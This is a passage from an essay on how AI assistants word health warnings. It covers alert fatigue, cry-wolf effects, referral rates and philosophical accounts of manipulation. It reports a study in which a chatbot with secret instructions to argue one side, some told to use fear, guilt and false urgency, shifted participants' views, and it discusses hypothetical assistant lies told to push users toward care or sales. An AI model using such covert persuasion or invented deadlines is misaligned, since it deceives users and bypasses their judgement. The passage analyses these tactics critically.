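This answer is short, calm and easy to follow, and it may be the best of the three for a user who is already frightened. But it gives a user who thinks they have pulled a muscle no reason to rearrange their day. In the six studies that Peters and colleagues included, efficacy information changed behaviour only when people also felt threatened. The answer also gives the user nothing to weigh, so they can't judge whether the trip is worthwhile.

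The answer could instead combine the threat with a step that the user can take today:

> This is probably a strain, but please get it checked today. You've had an eleven-hour flight and only one leg hurts, so there's a small chance, perhaps a few in a hundred, that it's a blood clot. A clot can be dangerous if it reaches the lungs, but a scan can usually find it, and blood thinners work well. Ring your GP surgery and ask for an urgent appointment, or call 111 if they can't see you. Tell them that one calf has hurt since a long flight. If you get chest pain or feel short of breath, call 999 straight away.

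The flight and the single sore leg show why the danger applies to this user, which makes the threat personal without exaggerating it. The severity takes up half a sentence. From the part about scans and blood thinners, the user learns that the action works, and this kind of efficacy information has the best evidence behind it. The phone numbers and suggested wording make the step easier to take. The evidence that such details persuade people is weaker, but they are useful even if they persuade nobody.

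A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal and colleagues gives some reason to include practical instructions in a warning. Students read a frightening booklet about tetanus that recommended vaccination. About 28% of those who also got a campus map and help with planning when to go went for the injection, compared with about 3% of the others. There was no clear difference in turnout between students who read more and less frightening versions of the booklet, but nobody went in a control group that got the plan without a frightening booklet. The two main groups had only about 30 students each, and walking across a campus is easier than getting a same-day appointment.

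The real obstacle may be getting an appointment. If the flyer replies that the surgery has nothing until Thursday, the assistant should tell them to call 111 now, explain that the service can direct them to somewhere that will see them today, and offer to help them describe the symptoms. It shouldn't repeat that clots can be fatal, because the flyer has accepted the threat and lacks a way to act on it.

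## What frequent warnings do to attention

One warning may be enough to send an airline passenger with a sore calf to a clinic, but most people who use an assistant regularly will see many warnings. If the assistant told them to see a doctor for last month's headache and last week's mosquito bite, they have some reason to skim past the same advice about a sore calf.

### How much a warning conveys

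Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant about symptoms that sound minor, and 100 of them (1%) have something dangerous. (These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.) The assistant adds "you should see a doctor" to 97% of its answers to people in danger and to 95% of its answers to everyone else. So 97 people in danger see the caveat, along with 9,405 people who are fine. Someone who sees it has a 97 in 9,502 chance of being in danger, which is still about 1%.

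A second assistant adds the same caveat for 90% of the people in danger and 5% of the rest. The caveat reaches 90 people in danger and 495 others, so about 15% of the people who see it (90 of 585) are in danger.

Bayes' rule puts this in a general form:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (share of dangerous cases with the warning / share of safe cases with the warning).

The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.02 for the first assistant and 18 for the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from the safe cases. The second assistant warns slightly fewer of the people in danger.

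A missing caveat is informative too. Without one, the chance of danger is about 0.6% with the first assistant and 0.1% with the second. If the action threshold is 2%, users of the first assistant should stay at home whether or not they see the caveat, so it can't help them decide. Users of the second should go if they see it and stay at home otherwise.

This calculation assumes that users know roughly how often the assistant warns people, which new users won't. It also applies only to warnings without a condition. "Call an ambulance if you become short of breath" can appear in every answer about a sore calf and still be useful, because users can tell whether they are short of breath, and that separates the dangerous cases from the safe ones.

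### Doctors who click past alerts

Hospital prescribing software has warned the same users many times a day for decades. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or trigger an allergy, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, quotes a definition of *alert fatigue* as doctors responding less to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly.

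*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides to be appropriate, so a high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite it as proof.

Even alerts with the most severe labels can be mostly unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood thinners caused half of the alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven called for anything the doctor hadn't already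 done.

High override rates show that most alerts carry little information, but not that doctors have stopped reading them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in one emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick, so some evidently still distinguish between cases.

Fatigue in the strict sense should make people respond to warnings less over time, and the evidence for this is mixed. The review of allergy checking cites a study of two large medical centres where the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. That is a small change over nine years, and the alerts may have become less useful. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a much more specific alert, for patients whose genes affect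 how they process certain painkillers. Doctors accepted it 60% of the time in both 2020 and 2024, and slightly more often in between.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways alerts could wear doctors down: overload from having too much to sort through at once, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A later review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports that the team found doctors paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. Assistants need different remedies for the two problems. An answer that lists a dozen danger signs, like the earlier reply about dizziness, can overload a first-time user, and the remedy is a shorter list. Desensitisation builds up across conversations, so shortening each answer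 may not prevent it.

Hospitals can also make serious alerts look different from minor ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital where the software graded alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital where it didn't. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes another hospital, where "warning" alerts stopped 54% of the prescriptions they flagged and "reminders" stopped 1%.

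These gaps are large, but they don't measure attention alone. Software can make a severe alert harder to dismiss, and doctors may have had better reasons to ignore the problems that the second hospital classed as reminders. Still, the results suggest that a low-level reminder does very little, and an assistant's standard line about seeing a doctor looks much more like a reminder than a warning.

### Road salt and tornadoes

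Weather forecasters worry about the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people distrust later warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested it with a game about road salt. In the game, which LeClerc (2014) describes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 354 students decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

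Most students also got advice from a computerised aid. The researchers set the aid to recommend salt at different probabilities of freezing, which changed how often it gave false alarms. Some students saw the probability of freezing beside the advice. The costs in the table are averages based on the forecast probabilities, so luck with the weather doesn't affect them.

| Aid advises salt at or above | Nights it advises salt | False alarms | Freezes it misses, out of 18 | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
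|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

An aid that recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights never missed a freeze, but students who had only its advice did no better than students who got no advice. Both groups lost $1,084 a night. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts for a warning that is nearly always on.

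The cry-wolf effect was weak. Moving the aid from the 20% setting to the 30% setting removed 11 false alarms but didn't significantly change the students' costs, their trust or how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability at the 20% setting saved $59 a night and made students follow the advice more closely. The probability let them tell a marginal alarm from a strong one. The experiment can't rule out a larger cry-wolf effect, because more than half of the alarms were false at every setting and the students were playing for a few dollars.

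Studies of real tornadoes disagree more sharply. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to local warning records. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took protective action. If anything, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

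Both studies have weaknesses that could explain the conflict. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as housing quality, that a statistical model of deaths can't fully adjust for. The survey relied on people's memories and couldn't include anyone who had ignored a warning and died. The false alarm rate was also high nearly everywhere the survey covered, averaging about 87% across respondents' counties, so it included few people with reliable warnings for comparison.

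Lim and colleagues also found that residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and that their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People can't trust warnings less because of false alarms they haven't noticed. False alarms may be easier to miss with tornadoes, since few people check whether one occurred, than with an assistant that told them to see a doctor about a mosquito bite.

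### Referrals and disclaimers from assistants

Advice to consult a professional is the assistant's equivalent of a routine alert. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured how often this advice appears in answers about mental health. They sent 41 language models 19 case descriptions, each in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. When a patient simply asked what the model would recommend, 95.5% of the answers advised consulting a professional.

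That isn't necessarily too many. Seventeen of the cases described conditions for which treatment was a reasonable option, so an adviser who referred exactly those patients would have a rate of 89%. The other two described ordinary stress and a recent bereavement, for which treatment was probably unnecessary. Across all three versions, the models still recommended a professional in 53% of answers about stress and 79% about bereavement, compared with 97% for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

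The likelihood ratio between the disorder and ordinary stress is therefore about 1.8. A referral with that ratio would raise a 1% risk to 1.8%. That is more informative than the first assistant's caveat in the invented example but far less so than the second's. The models could separate the cases better than their referrals did. When 29 of them rated possible treatments for the stressed person, they ranked "no treatment" first or joint first 93% of the time.

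Some models recommended a professional to every patient. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in all 285 of its answers, including those about ordinary stress, so no one could tell from its referrals which patients needed professional help. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a language model counted the referrals, and in a test sample it flagged 85% of the answers while human coders flagged 74%. The count also treats "see someone this week" and "a therapist could help if this lasts" as the same advice, though a user might learn a lot from the difference.

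Disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor" were even less informative, because they depended more on the model than on the user's condition. Their frequency ranged from 7% to 14% across cases, but from 0% to 91% across models.

Companies also display general warnings about AI, typically a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning would help people more. They divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual line below sample health conversations. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad answers and what was wrong with them.

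The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the group that saw only the usual line, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how.

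Neither lower trust nor higher confidence is good in itself. In the group that saw only the usual line, people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them, so some of these people probably needed to become less confident. Participants who knew more about AI became more confident after reading the cards. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people went on to rely on good answers and reject bad ones. Every group saw a disclaimer, so the experiment also can't show whether the usual line has any effect.

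A warning that is the same for every question gives people a reason to trust all of an assistant's answers less, but no way to tell which ones deserve less trust. A sentence about a particular answer's weak point, such as "I can't tell a strain from a clot without a scan," would be more useful.

### One missed emergency against many needless caveats

One participant in that experiment thought that every example should "just produce a warning that says 'CONSULT A REAL DOCTOR'". There is a serious argument for having an assistant warn everybody, since a caveat takes two seconds to read and a missed emergency can kill someone.

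The tradeoff depends on how many people act on the warning. The next table uses the same 10,000 hypothetical users, 100 of whom are in danger, and adds a guess about how many of the people who see a caveat go to a doctor because of it.

| Policy | Share who act on the caveat | People in danger who go | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat for nearly everyone | 30% | 29 | 2,822 |
| Selective caveat, no more persuasive | 30% | 27 | 149 |
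| Selective caveat, twice as persuasive | 60% | 54 | 297 |

If people respond equally to both kinds of caveat, warning nearly everyone gets two more people in danger to act, and causes about 1,270 needless trips for each of them. Someone who thought a missed emergency was 2,000 times as bad as a needless trip should accept that. But if people take the selective caveat more seriously, it can get more of the people in danger to act. With these figures, that happens once the share who act on it is about 8% higher, for example 32.5% instead of 30%. Beyond that point, even someone who didn't mind needless trips at all should prefer the selective caveat.

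It is uncertain whether real users respond this way. Evidence from hospitals that graded their alerts suggests that they might, but the survey of tornado warnings suggests that they might not. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the US National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant detecting fewer tornadoes.

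The selective policy also requires an assistant that can tell dangerous cases from safe ones. If it warned only 60% of the people in danger, its caveat would have to be about 1.6 times as persuasive as the routine one to persuade as many of them. Assistants that miss emergencies as often as some did in the triage tests should be cautious about dropping their routine caveats.

Worrying too much about warning fatigue can also do harm. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, points out that emergency agencies may delay a warning or play down a danger because they fear the public will tire of the message. An assistant could make the same mistake if its developer set a target for the number of warnings. If three of a user's questions in one week each involve a risk above the action threshold, all three answers should be urgent. Any reduction in warnings should come from answers about risks below the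 threshold, where the assistant can replace "see a doctor to be safe" with one specific sign that would change its advice. This keeps most of the protection the routine caveat was meant to provide and gives the user a reason to read the advice.

### Months with the same assistant

None of these studies follows people who use one assistant for a long time. Flathers and colleagues sent each model single messages, and Zhou and colleagues showed their warnings once and call the effects of repeated use an open question. Doctors are an imperfect substitute for long-term users because they have medical training, see alerts about other people and can't easily switch software. A user worried about their own leg may read a caveat that a busy doctor would dismiss, or may have stopped noticing such caveats months ago.

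It would help to know whether people learn how often their assistant warns them, and how many needless warnings it takes before they respond less. Even for prescribing software, *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design* notes little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts doctors will tolerate. Fatigue could also spread between subjects, so that needless warnings about tax make someone ignore a warning about chest pain. The review of allergy checking suggests that fatigue with one type of alert can reduce doctors' response to others.

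Companies also replace their assistants' models every few months, which can change what a warning means. A user may have learned over half a year that an assistant almost never says to see a doctor today, and does so only when the problem could be serious. If the next model gives that advice for every sore throat, the user will at first take it far too seriously. If the new model instead warns much less often than the old one, a user accustomed to frequent warnings may ignore the one that matters, and nothing on the screen will show that its meaning has changed.

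## Where urgency becomes manipulation

A developer whose users have stopped noticing warnings may be tempted to make the warnings more frightening. That might work for a while and save some lives. It might also be manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. A very broad one could rule out an urgent warning about a blood clot, while a very narrow one could allow an assistant to terrify people as long as every sentence was true.

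### Four messages about a sore calf

The definitions are easier to compare with some examples.

- An honest warning: the flyer with the sore calf reads that it is probably a strain, but that there is a small chance of a clot and a doctor should look at the leg today.
- An inflated warning: the train passenger whose calf isn't swollen, and whose chance of a clot is about 1 in 900, reads "STOP. Blood clots kill. Some people who died of one had only a sore calf at first." Every sentence is true.
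- A kind lie: the flyer says they will probably leave it until next week. To get them to a clinic, the assistant replies that treatment works only if it starts within six hours, which is false.
- A sales lie: the assistant offers the flyer its company's £40 video consultation and says the price doubles at midnight. It doesn't.

### Influence that people can't see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. The idea behind such definitions is that people can allow for an influence they know about, as they do with a car salesman's enthusiasm, but not for one they don't know about.

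Both lies are manipulation on this account, even the kind one, because the flyer doesn't know the deadline is invented. The honest warning is not manipulation, because the flyer can see what the assistant wants them to do and why.

The inflated warning is harder to classify. The passenger can't miss the capital letters, but can't see that a 1-in-900 risk is too small to justify them. If influence is covert only when the attempt to influence is hidden, this warning is not covert. But if it is enough that people don't see how the influence works, hardly any advice is open, because few people could explain how the order of a list affects them.

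Some manipulation also seems to happen in plain sight. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes an adult who sulks until a friend gives him what he wants, although the friend already knew he was upset. A companion chatbot that told users how lonely it would be if they logged off would be doing something similar. Defenders of the covert-influence view can reply that a person who recognises a sulk can weigh it like any other consideration. On their view, giving in is just a decision made for a bad reason, but that seems too generous to the sulker.

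### Pushing beliefs and feelings off course

Noggle pictures a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's beliefs, desires and emotions like levers, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most, as fear does when a tornado is coming. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator thinks is its ideal setting.

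On this view, appealing to fear isn't manipulative in itself. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating the listener. The honest warning is acceptable for the same reason, and it could be much more vivid if the flyer were complacent. Both lies are manipulative because they produce false beliefs.

The account also covers true statements that are irrelevant to the decision. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack reminds Jill of possible layoffs at her company so that she will be too anxious to argue about whose family to visit for the holidays. An insurer's assistant would be doing the same thing if it mentioned a customer's recent cancer scare while selling them phone insurance.

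An inflated warning is manipulation only if its author thinks it is inflated. Someone who honestly overestimates a danger and passes on the alarm isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith isn't lying, though both may deserve criticism for other reasons. Noggle prefers this definition partly because it ensures that at least the person doing the influencing can always tell whether it is manipulation. Outsiders usually can't, so he thinks a norm of feeling guilty about manipulation would work better than punishment.

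It isn't clear that AI assistants have intentions of the right kind, and it would be unwise to rely on their guilt. But outsiders can inspect an assistant in ways they can't inspect a friend. A developer can read its instructions and ask it the same question a thousand times, with and without something to sell. Whether the model meant to manipulate anyone hardly matters if the capital letters appear mainly when a paid consultation is on offer.

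### Bypassing reflection

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein writes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls manipulation "a form of trickery" and says it disrespects people's ability to make considered choices. As an example, he tells the interviewer that he will be terribly sad if people don't like his book, and that he has two children and two dogs.

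Sunstein notes that a passenger who warns a driver of an imminent crash isn't manipulating the driver. The example shows how much depends on the word "sufficiently". A shout of "Brake!" engages almost no deliberation, but the driver has no time to deliberate and would be grateful afterwards. The flyer has a few minutes to think, so an honest warning should include something to consider.

One of Sunstein's borderline cases resembles the inflated warning. Officials tell people that their chance of dying of heart disease will triple unless they take some precaution, when the risk would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He thinks this can reasonably be seen as an attempt to frighten people, and so as mild manipulation, though it may be justified if it saves enough lives. He is less troubled by messages that stress what people could lose, because readers can still work out the overall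 effect. His 2026 wording may be a little narrower, since it is debatable whether shouting a true statement is trickery.

| Message | Covert influence | Levers moved off course | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | No | No | No |
| Inflated warning | Depends on what has to be hidden | Yes, if its author knows it is inflated | Yes, mildly |
| Kind lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

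The accounts disagree only about the inflated warning, so a developer can ban invented deadlines and allow honest alarm without settling the philosophy. Deciding how strongly an assistant may word a true warning is much harder, and assistants face that decision constantly.

Some definitions of manipulation would exclude a lie told out of kindness. Sunstein discusses one by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, which covers only influence that is typically or probably against the person's own interest. He objects that someone can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up loving. He thinks such an act is still manipulation, though it may turn out to be justified.

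### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their minds after talking to it. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements in each country.

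Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the other. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, such as by signing a petition or staking part of their payment on an investment.

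The next table shows what percentage of the people who initially disagreed with the cards or the chatbot switched sides. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Subject | Read cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

To count the tactics, the researchers had another language model read the chatbot's replies and look for eight cues:

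- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against some other group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They did this only for the public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. An ordinary assistant, with no side to argue for, would probably use these cues less. In a separate test with simulated users, a model instructed to help them decide produced cues in 1.9% of its replies.

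More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy, the chatbot used manipulative cues over three times as often when told to, but the difference in influence (46% versus 49%) was not statistically significant. On health, however, the chatbot told to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the one given only a hidden goal. Nobody counted cues in the health conversations, so it isn't clear whether the tactics were responsible. Participants also rated the health chatbot as repetitive and not very helpful, especially the version with only a hidden goal.

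Appeals to fear were among the three most common cues, and people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained them. This doesn't show that fear backfires, since a chatbot may turn to scare tactics when someone is already resisting its arguments, and the meta-analyses of health warnings found that fear usually persuades people a little. Akbulut and colleagues also counted an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated a real danger or made one up, so their finding doesn't cover honest warnings like the one to the flyer.

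The study by Akbulut and colleagues is weak evidence on whether false urgency, such as an invented deadline, works. They single out fear, guilt, attacks on other groups and doubt about the user's surroundings as the cues linked to belief change, in either direction. Their analysis left out cues that appeared in too few conversations. None of the cues it covered was significantly linked to what people did, such as signing or donating.

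Its definition of false urgency is also rather loose. It covers pressing someone to decide by stressing a limited timeframe, without requiring the timeframe to be false. Someone applying it literally might flag "get that leg looked at today", although the word "false" in the name ought to prevent this. The model that counted the cues was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On some of the difficult examples, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would predict, and with ordinary raters no more than chance. Raters are likely to disagree about warnings that are inflated but factually accurate.

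The participants were not good at noticing the hidden goal, so users evidently can't be the main safeguard. After the policy conversations, participants rated their agreement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.64 out of 5 when the chatbot had only a hidden goal and 3.50 when it also had instructions to manipulate.

### Company rules and European law

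Anthropic's constitution lets Claude appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reasoning, and it should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. A business that builds a product on Claude can't remove the ban on using false urgency against users' interests, which rules out the sales lie. That ban might not cover the kind lie, but the constitution's honesty rules do, because they forbid even white lies.

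OpenAI's Model Spec focuses on the assistant's motives. It prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through "psychological manipulation", concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Separate honesty rules prohibit misleading people, which would rule out lying to be kind or to make a sale. The Model Spec covers exaggerated warnings less clearly than Anthropic's rule does, which directly requires emotional appeals to fit the facts.

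The companies also differ on danger to life. Anthropic requires Claude to point people to emergency services or give them basic safety information, and businesses that use Claude can't switch this requirement off, whereas OpenAI's rule on imminent harm is that the assistant may raise the danger without being asked. If it does, it should explain its reasoning and offer concrete guidance. Requiring an explanation is useful because a warning given with reasons is much harder to exaggerate.

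Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if those techniques meet three conditions. They must aim at, or result in, a serious distortion of someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead the person to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And that decision must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm condition.

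The harm condition excludes many cases. The sales lie is deceptive and may well change what the flyer does, but losing £40 is probably not significant harm. Getting a pensioner to move their savings into a terrible investment with the same trick probably would be. The kind lie would usually be excluded too, since its likely result is a leg scan. An inflated warning might meet the condition if it drove someone with severe health anxiety into a crisis.

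Other laws fill part of the gap. EU consumer law already covers false urgency in sales fairly well. It prohibits businesses from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into a decision, and nobody has to prove significant harm.

A developer also can't use harm as its only test, because it has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has come to harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat the manipulative process as a harm in itself. They add that small harms to individuals can amount to a large one for society. If a million people each lost £40 to an invented deadline, the total would be £40 million. A regulator might be able to consider this to some extent, since the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time.

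### Exaggerating for someone's own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that calling an act manipulative usually implies criticism, but leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it may be justified. So even if the kind lie is manipulation, it might be the right thing to say.

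The argument for the six-hour lie can be put in numbers. Suppose 6,000 flyers have sore calves and about 100 of them have a clot. If the honest warning gets 60% of the flyers to a clinic that day and the lie gets 80% (both percentages are invented), the lie gets 20 more people with clots to a clinic, along with 1,180 more people who are fine. Many people would accept 59 needless trips for each extra person with a clot who gets to a clinic.

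Sunstein takes this sort of argument seriously. He argues that if we judge manipulation by its effect on people's welfare, the main objection is that people usually know their own interests better than manipulators do, and that manipulators tend to serve themselves. A rule against manipulation works well in general but can be wrong when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person. An assistant may know far more about clots than the flyer does. Advertisers and fraudsters will also keep exploiting people's weaknesses even if well-meaning advisers refuse to.

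The lie would probably come out, and the numbers would then look worse. About 4,800 people would arrive at clinics, and some would mention the six-hour limit to a doctor. A family doctor's white lie to one patient may stay private, but that is less likely when an assistant tells the same lie to everyone. Suppose that afterwards only 45% of users act on an urgent warning, instead of 60%. Out of every hundred later emergencies, 15 fewer people would get prompt care. After two hundred, 30 people would have missed prompt care because of the lie, compared with the 20 who got it because of the lie. Nobody knows how far trust would fall, and it might fall less than this, given how weak the cry-wolf effect was in the road-salt game. But the forecasting aid in that game made honest mistakes, and people may be less forgiving of a lie.

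A false deadline can also backfire immediately. A flyer who doesn't read the message until the next morning, or whose leg had already hurt for a day when they asked, would conclude that the six hours are up and treatment no longer works. Another might leave a small child alone to get to the clinic in time, when it would have been fine to find a babysitter and go that evening. The assistant can't foresee every such situation, and a user who believes the deadline has no way to correct for it.

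Exaggerating the tone without lying is easier to defend. Some flyers are sure they are too young to have a clot, and may dismiss a warning that mentions only a "small chance". A vivid sentence about what a clot can do might give them a more accurate sense of the danger than a dry one. On Noggle's account that isn't manipulation, provided the aim is to produce as much fear as the situation warrants. The same sentence would be wrong for someone who is already frightened. An assistant should therefore use more vivid language only when it has some evidence of complacency, such as the user saying they will leave it until next week.

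Sunstein concludes that a person's consent can justify manipulating them. If a student who always hands work in late asks an assistant to pretend that every deadline is two days earlier, the assistant does nothing wrong by going along with it. A general line in the terms of service about "motivational messaging" would not be consent of this kind.

Without such a request, the case against inventing facts seems stronger, mainly because the assistant has honest alternatives. It can explain why the danger applies to this user, say that treatment works, and help with the appointment. It is hard to show that a lie would get many more people to a clinic than a good honest answer would, and no study seems to have compared the two.

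### Checking an urgent answer

A developer's most basic check is whether an answer's urgency matches the evidence. The recommended step should follow from the odds and consequences, and any deadline should come from a fact about the world. "Today" passes for the flyer because a clot can move to the lungs at any time. "Within six hours" fails because nothing changes at the six-hour mark. The inflated warning also fails, since a 1-in-900 chance is below the 2% threshold used earlier.

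This check catches honest mistakes as well as manipulation, which is useful because both harm the user. But it depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with a wasted trip, and people disagree about that. It can also miss manipulation that relies on accurate facts. If the price of the video consultation really did double at midnight, the deadline would be true, but mentioning it to a frightened person could still be a way to rush them into buying.

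Another check is whether the assistant could tell the user why it chose that tone. For the honest warning, the explanation might be "I mentioned the clot because people often mistake one for a strain, and you've just had a long flight." The flyer would probably take the warning more seriously after hearing that. For the kind lie, it would be "I said six hours because I thought you'd put it off otherwise", and for the sales lie, "I said midnight because people buy more when they think time is short." Either lie would stop working once the user heard the reason for it. Sunstein similarly says that the mark of manipulation is often a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards.

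Passing this check doesn't prove that an answer is acceptable. Sunstein argues that being transparent about manipulation does not justify it, and sulking to get one's way is no better when the person admits to it. Asking the assistant to explain its tone also may not be reliable, because a language model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with the real cause, especially if the tone is a habit from training. An explanation is more convincing if the tone stays the same when the company has nothing to gain.

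Urgent advice should also leave the user able to weigh the reasons and decide not to follow it. For that, they need a rough idea of the odds, what could happen if they wait, and what would change the advice. A flyer who knows only that clots kill can't sensibly decide whether to pick up the children from school before getting checked, but could if they also knew that the chance of a clot was perhaps a few in a hundred. In a real emergency, such as a fire, the assistant can explain its reasons once everyone is outside.

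How much information a person can weigh also depends on their state of mind. A sentence that most people would find sobering might leave someone with severe health anxiety unable to think about anything else for a week. If a user has already had a clear scan and has asked about clots four times today, a fifth accurate description of an embolism would not help them reason. The assistant should say what the scan showed and which new symptoms would matter.

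### A flat tone about a grave danger

These checks are meant to catch excessive urgency, but an answer can also mislead by being too calm. Suppose a user writes on a January evening that everyone in the house has a headache and feels sick, and that they all felt better while they were out. An assistant might reply that headaches have many causes, including dehydration, stress, viral infections, poor sleep and carbon monoxide, and suggest having the boiler serviced. Every statement in that reply is accurate, but the pattern strongly suggests carbon monoxide, which could kill the whole family overnight.

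People treat tone as information. A reader who finds carbon monoxide fifth in a list, between poor sleep and a suggestion about servicing, will reasonably infer that the danger isn't urgent. People who need to ask don't already know which facts matter most, which weakens the argument that a neutral answer is enough because it gives adults all the facts to weigh for themselves.

Whether such an answer is also manipulation depends on how it came about. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, as well as flooding someone with irrelevant facts so that they miss the important one. If a landlord's assistant buried the carbon monoxide warning in a long list so that the landlord could avoid paying for an engineer, that would be manipulation on both his account and the covert-influence view. If a developer had merely trained the assistant to sound even-handed about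 everything, the same answer would be a serious mistake but probably not manipulation, though the family would be in just as much danger.

An assistant can make its answer urgent enough without capital letters or a description of how people die. For example, "This could be carbon monoxide. Get everyone outside now, and call the gas emergency line from there" is calm and about as urgent as a message can be.

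## Testing and training assistants on the decisions users make

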